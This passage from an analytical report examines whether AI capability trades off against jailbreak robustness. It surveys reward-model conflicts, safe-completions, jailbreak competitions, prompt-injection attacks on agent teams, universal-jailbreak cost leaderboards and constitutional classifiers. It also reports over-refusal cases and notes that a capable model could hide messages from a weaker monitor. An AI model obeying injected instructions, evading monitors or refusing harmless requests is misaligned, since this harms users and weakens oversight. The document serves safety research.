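Changing the data can help too. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) rewrote training prompts so each involved several goals, and reported a 4.6% improvement in overall reward. These main comparisons all use fixed sets of prompts, so they can't show whether the better-balanced models also resist an attacker who adapts.

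### A conflict in the labels

Lee and colleagues also measured how much the goals conflict before any multi-objective training. They used a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model to score answers from a model trained only by SFT. The two reward models ranked only 26.0% of answer pairs in the same order on HH-RLHF, and 26.1% on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions. Unrelated scores would agree on half the pairs. The rank correlation was about −0.65 on both datasets, so answers that ranked high on one goal tended to rank low on the other. Agreement was higher for humour and helpfulness, at 36% to 38%, and for the quality and faithfulness of summaries, at 44%.

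For harmful prompts, we would expect this from the way people label the data. A rater asked which answer to a bomb-making request is more helpful, without regard to safety, will pick the one with the instructions, while a rater judging harmlessness will pick the refusal. The two sets of labels conflict, so no algorithm can satisfy both. If a model complies with a share c of such requests, it scores c for helpfulness and 1 − c for harmlessness, as in the two-answer example above. Better optimisation can bring the sum of the two scores up to 1 but no higher.

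Some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is probably due to reward model error, however. Lee and colleagues noticed that models trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while another harmlessness model penalised them. Explaining the benefits of yogurt is harmless, so a better reward model would remove this part of the trade-off.

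The reward models' disagreement doesn't seem to be limited to harmful requests. Lee and colleagues describe the BeaverTails prompts as genuinely harmful, while HH-RLHF also contains many harmless ones. If the reward models disagreed only about harmful requests, they should have agreed more often on HH-RLHF, but the two agreement figures are almost identical. However, the averages may include pairs of answers to different prompts, which reward models aren't trained to compare. The 26% also comes from two small reward models built on GPT-2, and others could conflict more or less.

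*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that a reward model trained on both goals often fell well short of models trained on one. But the goals didn't always conflict. On tests of factual accuracy and precise instruction following, the model trained on harmlessness alone beat the one trained on helpfulness alone.

*EvoPref* (2026) reports a similar-looking correlation of −0.67 between helpfulness and harmlessness, but calculated across trained models rather than answers. Its method deliberately keeps models with different trade-offs. Models spread along a trade-off frontier will show a negative correlation however good the frontier is, so this figure doesn't measure how strongly the goals conflict.

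None of these measurements test whether learning mathematics makes a model easier to jailbreak. A correct solution to an equation is both helpful and harmless, so raters have nothing to disagree about. When mathematics training weakens refusals, or safety training lowers reasoning accuracy, the labels for harmful prompts can't be the cause. The 26% figure therefore isn't evidence that reasoning ability reduces robustness, because being "helpful" in these measurements is different from being good at reasoning.

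### Requests that look alike

The strongest case for a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is a request that harmless and harmful users would word in nearly the same way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to refuse harmful requests. The model fully answered a neutral engineering question about an ignition circuit but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same technical details. People who work with fireworks might need those details for legitimate reasons.

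To illustrate the choice this creates, suppose a model sorts 100 harmless and 100 harmful chemistry requests by how suspicious they look. It rates 70 of the harmless requests low-risk, 25 medium and 5 high, and 5 of the harmful ones low-risk, 25 medium and 70 high. A model that is better at telling them apart rates 85 of the harmless requests low-risk, 12 medium and 3 high, and 3 of the harmful ones low-risk, 12 medium and 85 high.

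| Model | Requests it refuses | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | High-risk only | 30 | 5 |
| Original | Medium and high | 5 | 30 |
| More discerning | High-risk only | 15 | 3 |
| More discerning | Medium and high | 3 | 15 |

If the developer moves the original model's refusal threshold so that it answers fewer harmful requests, the model also refuses more harmless ones. The more discerning model makes fewer errors of both kinds at either threshold, which improves the tradeoff. Telling harmful requests from harmless ones is a capability, so a capability gain could make a model both safer and more helpful.

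Even a model with good judgment can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones when the wording is identical, though. Suppose 10 of the harmless requests are word for word the same as 10 of the harmful ones. The model fails 10 harmless users if it refuses all 20 requests, and helps 10 harmful users if it answers them all. Refusing some and answering the rest still produces 10 errors on average, however capable the model is. To do better, the developer needs more information, such as verified evidence of who is asking, or a different kind of answer.

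Jailbreaks exploit the same overlap. An attacker who disguises a harmful request as fiction or homework is trying to make it pass as low-risk. If the model can't distinguish the disguised request from similar harmless ones, the developer can stop the attack only by making the model refuse those too. This is one way robustness can lead to over-refusal in released systems.

### Answers that help partly

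OpenAI's "safe-completions" change the kind of answer. Instead of deciding whether a request deserves an answer, the model tries to be as helpful as it can without giving unsafe content. SFT first teaches it three ways to respond: answer in full, give only general and non-operational guidance, or decline with an explanation and safer alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

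Helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1. Suppose that, for a risky question, full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a partial answer scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so the partial answer ranks first. An answer with a safety score of 0 always gets a product of 0, however helpful it is. A weighted sum with 80% of the weight on helpfulness gives 0.8, 0.68 and 0.28, so the full instructions rank first despite being unsafe.

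OpenAI also counts indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining or a useful alternative. A good refusal can therefore score as helpful, which changes the labels that created the conflict. In the example with identical requests, suppose a partial answer gives harmless users 60% of what they need and gives harmful users nothing they can use. Harmless users then lose as much help as they would from 4 refusals, instead of 10.

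To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model. The versions differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe-completions. The researchers compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the refusal-trained version on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Yuan and colleagues also report that its failures were less severe and its answers substantially more helpful. They saw similar patterns when they compared o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, although those models differ in many other ways.

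Since the controlled comparison held the rest of the training constant, it is good evidence that refusal training was not on the frontier for dual-use requests. The helpfulness result is harder to interpret because Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness only over safe answers, so the two versions' averages cover different sets of answers. The result also depends on OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour, which determines whether a partial answer counts as safe. OpenAI had revised that policy to permit general information that its models would earlier have refused to give.

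The line between helpful and harmful answers can be hard to draw. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, and tested 20 models on them. General answers to the dual-use prompts were often unsafe, even without step-by-step instructions, because they could still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. Answers were much safer when the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. Models also struggled more to stay safe when explaining or troubleshooting than when writing plans and procedures, where the danger is more obvious.

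Uppaal and colleagues also multiply safety by helpfulness, and even the best model averaged only 0.56 out of 1. A perfect score isn't realistic, since there is little safe help to give on the malicious prompts, but the average on dual-use prompts alone was only 0.48. Most of that loss came from unsafe answers rather than caution. When a model answered both the harmless and the dual-use version of a task safely, its score on the dual-use version was only 0.04 lower. Safety therefore reduced helpfulness very little on these tasks, though they may have been the easier ones.

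Small changes in wording could still make a safe dual-use answer unsafe. An attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works, so a model that gives good partial answers on average may still be easy to jailbreak.

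## Comparisons across released models

Most of the training experiments used small open models, and many tested only plain requests. Released models, including the most capable ones, have faced far more determined attackers. If capability gains reduce robustness, more capable released models should tend to be easier to jailbreak, unless their developers compensated with extra safety work.

### A competition to attack 22 models

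*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a contest in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight developers for $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted the contest in March and April 2025, and the sponsors included the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Each model worked as an agent with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. An attack succeeded if the agent broke the rules it had been given, for example by buying a gun for a user whose age was given as 14.

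The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model repeatedly failed on every target behaviour, so the models differed only in how often attacks worked. Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust.

Many of these attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a log file. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Direct attempts to get prohibited content, such as malicious code, are the closest match to ordinary jailbreaks, and they worked 4.8% of the time. A model's overall score therefore depends partly on how well it ignores instructions hidden in what it reads, which is a different skill from refusing harmful requests.

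The researchers took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. They then compared each model's average vulnerability with its capability, measured by its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but the researchers found too many exceptions to call the pattern consistent. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found an R² of 0.097 for this relation in the competition data, slightly in favour of the more capable models.

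The R² of 0.097 means that a straight-line relation with capability accounts for 9.7% of the variation in robustness, and other differences between the models account for the rest. Its square root gives a correlation of about 0.31, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Guessing each model's robustness from its capability would give a typical error only about 5% smaller than guessing the average every time.

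Even that weak relation is uncertain. If the 22 models were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.13 to 0.65, so the true relation could be absent or fairly strong. But they aren't independent, because models from one developer often share training data, safety methods and staff. The competition found signs of this dependence, with attacks transferring especially well between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. If the 22 models were only as informative as eight independent ones, one for each developer, the interval would widen to between −0.50 and 0.83, which includes both a substantial trade-off and a large benefit from capability.

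Pooling developers can even reverse the direction of a relation, as these made-up scores show.

| Model | Capability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Company X, older | 50 | 85 |
| Company X, newer | 60 | 80 |
| Company Y, older | 70 | 95 |
| Company Y, newer | 80 | 90 |

Each company lost five points of robustness when it made its model more capable, but a line through all four models still slopes upwards because Company Y builds better models and better defences. A weak positive correlation across the industry is therefore compatible with a trade-off inside every company, although it is not evidence of one.

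### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found a much stronger relation by measuring the capability of the attacker as well as the target. They fine-tuned 22 open language models on close to 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals, then used them to attack 29 targets with four methods, including PAIR. This gave more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker got up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

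Stronger attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted this relation:

logit(attack success rate) = k · [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

The logit of a proportion p is log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The median fit had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The strongest attacker scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. The formula predicts that this attacker would succeed on 68% of requests against a target that scored 40%, 31% against an equally capable target, and 9% against a target that scored 80%.

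Only part of this evidence bears on whether capability protects a model. Each fitted curve covers one target and varies only the attacker, so its slope shows that stronger attackers do better. The evidence about targets comes from comparing them with each other. Capability accounted for 83% of the variation in the highest success rate against each target, excluding four models that didn't fit.

The four exceptions were early Llama models (Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Llama 2), which were all much more robust than their capability predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that intensive safety training was the reason, since Llama 2 was known to refuse even harmless requests and Llama 3 8B appears to have been trained on adversarial attacks. Later Llama releases, some far more capable, lost this extra robustness. If Meta gave it up to reduce over-refusal, it traded robustness for helpfulness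 on harmless requests rather than for reasoning or knowledge.

Panfilov and colleagues gave all the targets the same safety instructions, taken from Llama 2, to make the comparison fairer, but they couldn't equalise the targets' training. They note that the computation spent on safety training might predict robustness better than MMLU-Pro scores do, but developers rarely disclose it. The most capable targets came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which may also have spent the most on safety.

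Those targets were also more capable than every attacker in the study, so the low attack success rates against them may reflect weak attackers as much as strong defences. A better attack method let weaker attackers overcome a larger capability gap. If stronger models are better attackers, an unchanged model can become easier to break after its release when someone publishes a more capable open model to attack it with.

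### Agents that carry out more harm

An agent benchmark seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) tests five teams of agents built for jobs such as planning travel and writing code. In the main test, one corrupted agent tries to manipulate the others in its team into taking one of 238 harmful actions, such as deleting the user's files. In a simpler attack, the user's request ends with an instruction to ignore everything else and take the harmful action. In another, a corrupted tool delivers the instruction. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

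| Models compared | Corrupted agent | Instruction in the request | Corrupted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B → Llama 70B | 67.6 → 81.7 | 52.0 → 64.1 | 27.5 → 30.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-4.1 | 62.4 → 75.5 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | 70.8 → 40.1 | 60.0 → 40.6 | 59.4 → 37.6 |

Nöther and colleagues report a clear trend in which models that produced better work were also more vulnerable. The larger Llama and the stronger GPT model, for example, did more harm under attack. Qwen3, a reasoning model, is an exception to the pattern of newer, stronger models being less safe, though not in every job. In travel planning, attacks succeeded 94.6% of the time against Qwen3, compared with 75.5% against Qwen2.5.

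Attacker strength explains some of the disagreement with Panfilov and colleagues. In the corrupted-agent test, the attacker runs on the same model as its victims, so a more capable target also faces a more capable attacker. The capability gap is always zero, so the formula above would predict the same success rate for every model. Capability could therefore help a model resist a fixed attacker without helping it in this test.

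It can't be the whole explanation, though. The instruction added to the request has the same wording for every model, and Llama 70B still did 12 points worse than Llama 8B on that test.

The rest probably depends on how each study defined success. Panfilov and colleagues counted harmful text, while Nöther and colleagues checked whether an agent had actually carried out the action. Suppose a small model goes along with 80% of attacks but manages the harmful action in only 60% of those cases, for an attack success rate of 48%. A larger model that goes along with 70% and manages the action 90% of the time has a rate of 63%. The larger model goes along with fewer attacks but completes more harmful actions. Panfilov and colleagues cite a similar result by Brian Huang, Maximilian Li and Leonard Tang, who found that weaker models often failed to produce harmful output because they weren't good enough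 at the task. A more capable model may also follow an attacker's instructions more closely, just as it follows a user's.

When Nöther and colleagues added another agent to watch the team's messages and stop the work if it saw an attack, the attack success rate fell by 55% for Llama 70B and 27% for GPT-4.1, relative to the original rates. The quality of the teams' plans in ordinary use didn't fall significantly. At least that much of the harm was therefore due to missing defences and could be avoided without making the models less capable.

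### Safety scores that measure capability

Competence, like incompetence, can make a model look safe on some tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked which safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the models differ most. That score captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmarks. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability score and their ranking on each safety benchmark.

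Tests of "alignment" with human preferences tracked capability closely. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which rates answers in a conversation, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Pairs of capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5%, so MT-Bench tracks capability about as closely as they track each other. A developer could get a higher MT-Bench score by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

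According to Panfilov and colleagues' summary, Ren and colleagues found that jailbreaks written the way a person might write them succeeded less often against more capable models. If robustness were traded off against capability, they should have succeeded more often. But this comparison is also across developers, so it can't show whether the capable models resisted because they understood the requests better or because their makers had invested more in safety.

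Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. By roughly that standard, the 0.31 correlation in the agent competition is also low, so making a model smarter doesn't seem to automatically make it resistant to determined attackers.

### The models of late 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now covers 54 models on each of two tests of misuse safeguards, which use jailbreaks to seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Some attacks use a single message and others a longer conversation. The score is the chance that one attempt succeeds. These were the results for three models added in mid-November 2026.

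| Model | Chemical (%) | Biological (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

If someone made 50 independent attempts to get help with chemical weapons, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 51% against GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

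Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, measures capability with an Intelligence Index that combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In October it gave GPT-6 Astra 57, GPT-6.1 Sol 55 and Gemini 4 Argon 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests under FAR.AI's attacks, scored 46. The more capable models thus seem harder to jailbreak, but the evidence is weak because the GPT and Gemini versions don't match those in the tracker, FAR.AI used different attacks, and the four models come from only three companies.

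Gray Swan also ran a new public competition from 16 to 27 November. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). Panfilov and colleagues had forecast that human attackers would gradually become less effective as models overtook them. That may still be happening, but 1,179 participants broke at least one model.

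Robustness also varies widely between models outside this competition. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's July test of four leading models, found that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, but that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. All four were frontier models, so differences in safeguards seem a more likely explanation than capability alone. Break rates also don't measure how much damage a successful jailbreak can do. A capable model generally keeps most of its ability when jailbroken, so two equally robust models don't necessarily pose equal risks.

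### Successive models from one developer

Comparing models from the same company removes some of the differences in safety spending and methods, though companies also change these between releases. The 2025 competition included two useful pairs from OpenAI. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but it wasn't proportionally more robust. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable, but their attack success rates differed substantially.

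The competition also tested whether longer reasoning, which can improve a model's answers without further training, affects its robustness. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while extra reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

Results for the other pairs are mixed. Later Llama models lacked the unusual robustness of the early ones, and GPT-4.1 did more harm than GPT-4o-mini in the agent tests, while Qwen3 did less than Qwen2.5. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had lower break rates than its sibling Sol, although the difference on biological weapons was only 0.4 points. For some kinds of request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

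If capability gains consistently reduced robustness, robustness should change in the same direction across most of these pairs. It doesn't, which suggests that a developer's safety work between releases matters more than the size of the capability gain. This evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment because developers may restore robustness lost during capability training before each release, and the finished models' scores wouldn't show that this had happened.

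### Refusals from the model and from the interface

Some of a closed model's robustness to jailbreaks may come from outside the model. Users usually reach a closed model through the developer's app or API, and a separate classifier may screen their requests before they reach the model.

Claude Fable 5 shows how much this can affect a test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that, when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt sent through the API, the tester got a refusal unless they chose to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which consists of economically useful work rather than attacks.

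Safeguards of this kind can therefore lower a capability score without making the model less capable. Suppose Fable 5 could solve 70% of the flagged tasks. If every flag counts as a failure, its overall score falls by 5.6 points. If the older model answers instead and solves 60% of them, the score falls by only 0.8 points. The way testers handled refusals would account for 4.8 of the 5.6 points, though the whole drop could look like a heavy alignment tax.

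The same problem affects comparisons between open and closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that covers 56 models. It tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open models locally, without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifier out. But a closed model that beats an open one on this index may do so because of its classifier, better-trained refusals, or both.

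The index combines four public benchmarks with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. The overall score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals, so it isn't a measure of jailbreak robustness. If refusals had twice the weight, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 90, the same as a model that refused 99% and answered 72%.

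Interfaces can also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks model responses to 542 biology prompts, which experts sorted by risk. Most models behaved consistently between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. A looser classifier could cause such a jump without further training of the model, so a refusal rate for a closed model needs a date as well as a version number.

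## Tests of safeguards: what effort buys and what it costs

Professional attackers have gathered some of the most direct evidence on under-investment by recording how much time or money they need to break different products.

### Hours of expert time

The AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025 it had found one in every system it had tested. Since a pass-or-fail result would be the same for all of them, the Institute compares their defenses by how long its experts took to find a jailbreak.

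| What the experts compared | Faster to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, both for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, for other misuse and for biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, both for biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

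For the earlier of the two systems released six months apart, the experts used an already public attack that worked on 98% of requests. For the later system, they had to invent a new attack, which worked on 89%. The Institute doesn't name the systems or say how capable they were, but the later one was probably more capable, and its developer still made it much harder to break.

The comparison within one model is more informative because it holds general capability fixed. The experts attacked the same parameters but needed about 30 times as long to get help with biological misuse. General capability can't explain that gap, because only the kind of request and the defences against it differed. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's tests, attributes the gap to the developers' dedicated investment in defending against a narrow set of biological requests.

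The AI Security Institute notes that information useful for biological misuse has fewer benign uses than information useful for some other kinds of misuse, so a developer can block more of it without turning away many legitimate users. Security professionals, by contrast, often need the same information as hackers. Some of the 30-fold gap may therefore exist because robustness takes less effort in biology, and the same effort might achieve much less elsewhere.

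That can't explain the gap between the two developers, because both tests covered biological misuse. Their models may have differed in capability, but the Institute found little relation between capability and robustness across models. It attributes differences between developers mostly to the effort and resources they put into defences.

Davies calls expert time a pretty rough metric. An expert may get lucky or already know an attack that works. A difference between five hours and seven would therefore mean little, but luck is a poor explanation for a difference between ten minutes and five hours.

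### The cost of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) measured the same thing in dollars. The researchers broke jailbreaks down into 67 components and recombined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. They tested these attacks on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

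| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

An attacker picking combinations at random would need about 16 tries on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker with some expertise would succeed in most attempts on Grok.

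The zeros don't prove that the other two models are secure. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which take more resources but can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Compared with human labels, their automated judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the counts are probably too low.

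Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, older models from the same developers, also withstood every attack, so robustness varied more by developer than by model version. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had a similar or larger number in each of the other four areas. Targeted work on biology is a simpler explanation for this pattern than capability alone.

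FAR.AI attributes the weaknesses it found to under-investment. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness belonged to a known class of attack, and other developers already run defences against each class. The strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady work. This argument is persuasive but incomplete, because every request in the test was harmful. The results therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refuse more harmless requests, a trade-off their developers may have accepted for the extra robustness.

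A test from May 2026 is a clearer case. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. The model refused every harmful request they put to it directly. They then tried three attacks, which took an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

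Someone had already published the 15-minute attack on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, the model's predecessor, and it worked on the new model without any changes. Training a model against an attack whose exact text is known is among the easiest safety work a developer can do. DeepSeek either didn't do this or did it badly. Such training might not have helped against the other two attacks, so the test doesn't show how much robustness DeepSeek could have had at the same capability.

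### Trained refusals and outside classifiers

FAR.AI reached all its leaderboard models through their developers' interfaces, so its results combine the models' trained refusals with any separate classifiers. Classifiers may also account for much of the five hours that the AI Security Institute needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse, since developers sometimes build classifiers for one category of misuse and rely on the model's own refusals for the others.

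Only robustness trained into the model itself can be traded off against capability during post-training. A separate classifier has its own parameters, which training the main model on mathematics doesn't change.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measured the two defences separately. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate examples from it to train two classifiers. One checks what the user sends. The other scores the model's answer as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway.

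They then tested different sets of defences on a sample of prompts from a contest in which people had tried to break the system.

| Defences | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | About 16 |
| Trained refusals | About 14 |
| Trained refusals and input classifier | 2 |
| Trained refusals and both classifiers | 0.5 |

The rate without defences is low, probably because many contestants had reworded the questions so much that they were no longer requesting the original harmful information. A second test avoided this problem by dropping any jailbreak that failed against a model without safety training. Of the remaining jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against trained refusals alone, and fewer than 5% succeeded once the classifiers were added.

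Trained refusals stopped roughly one attack in seven in both tests, and the classifiers stopped most of the rest. So a product can be very robust even if its underlying model is not. Neither test compared a model before and after capability training, so we can't attribute the weak refusals to capability gains. The refusals may have been just as weak before that training.

The cleanest test for under-investment is to add safety work while holding capability fixed, and the same study comes close to this. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes, and others with different amounts of training data and of artificial variation in the examples. At the same rate of false alarms, larger classifiers and those trained on more data caught more attacks, and more variation generally helped too. The model the classifiers protected stayed the same throughout, so its capability couldn't have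 changed.

A more capable main model can still make a classifier less effective. The AI Security Institute points out that a capable model may be able to exchange messages with an attacker in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. A developer that upgrades the main model but keeps the old classifier could therefore make its product less robust, even if the model's own refusals are as good as before. The developer can fix this with a better classifier, which costs money but doesn't require a less capable model.

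### What the classifiers cost

Anthropic's first prototype was very robust. Contestants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to jailbreak it, and none of the 113 reports they submitted contained adequate answers to all ten target questions. But it also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impossible to sell.

Most of those refusals turned out to be unnecessary for robustness. Sharma and colleagues added many more kinds of harmless content to the constitution, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, refusals fell to about 1.74% of traffic, and the attack success rate on the sampled prompts fell too. The contestants never got to attack the improved version, so it may be less robust than these results suggest. A version limited to chemical weapons raised refusals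 by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

The next generation of classifiers needed much less compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems, using paid attackers to look for high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. The compute figures in this table are relative to the older type of classifier system, which is set at 100, not to the compute used by the model itself.

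| System | Computing cost | Vulnerabilities found / attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Single "exchange" classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050 |

The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the question, so it can catch answers that would look harmless by themselves, but it is also the most expensive. The cascade saves money by screening all traffic with a smaller classifier, which costs about a third as much as the main one, and sending only about 10% on to the main classifier. If the main classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the cascade costs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units.

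The production system replaces the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple formula that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harm. The model computes this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier, which brings the added compute to roughly 0.055 units, an eighth of the cascade's. For those conversations, the system combines the scores of the probe and the main classifier, which tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

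Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure comes from the 2025 study. In the newer comparison, the older type of system refused 0.073% of traffic, so the production system's refusal rate is only about 32% lower. The production system also refuses slightly more than the cascade does.

The gain in robustness is uncertain too, because the attackers found so few vulnerabilities. If the production system were no better than the older type, we would expect about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, where attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. None of the three is unbreakable, and experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated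 tools.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions while using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who has to use such methods gets worse help than someone who jailbreaks DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which loses almost no capability. But the two attacks reduced accuracy by different amounts, so a future one might do less damage.

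By these averages, protecting a model against a narrow set of dangers now adds few refusals and little computation. The production system defended better than the older type of system while refusing less and using less computation, although the two guarded different Claude models. The older system therefore can't have been on the Pareto frontier.

### Users who lose access

An average refusal rate reveals little about which users get refused. A chemist may regularly run into a chemical-weapons classifier that someone who uses Claude for cooking and tax returns may never notice. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions.

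When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it fell back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on certain subjects. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists these as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another one. Anthropic said the fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also said it had set the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

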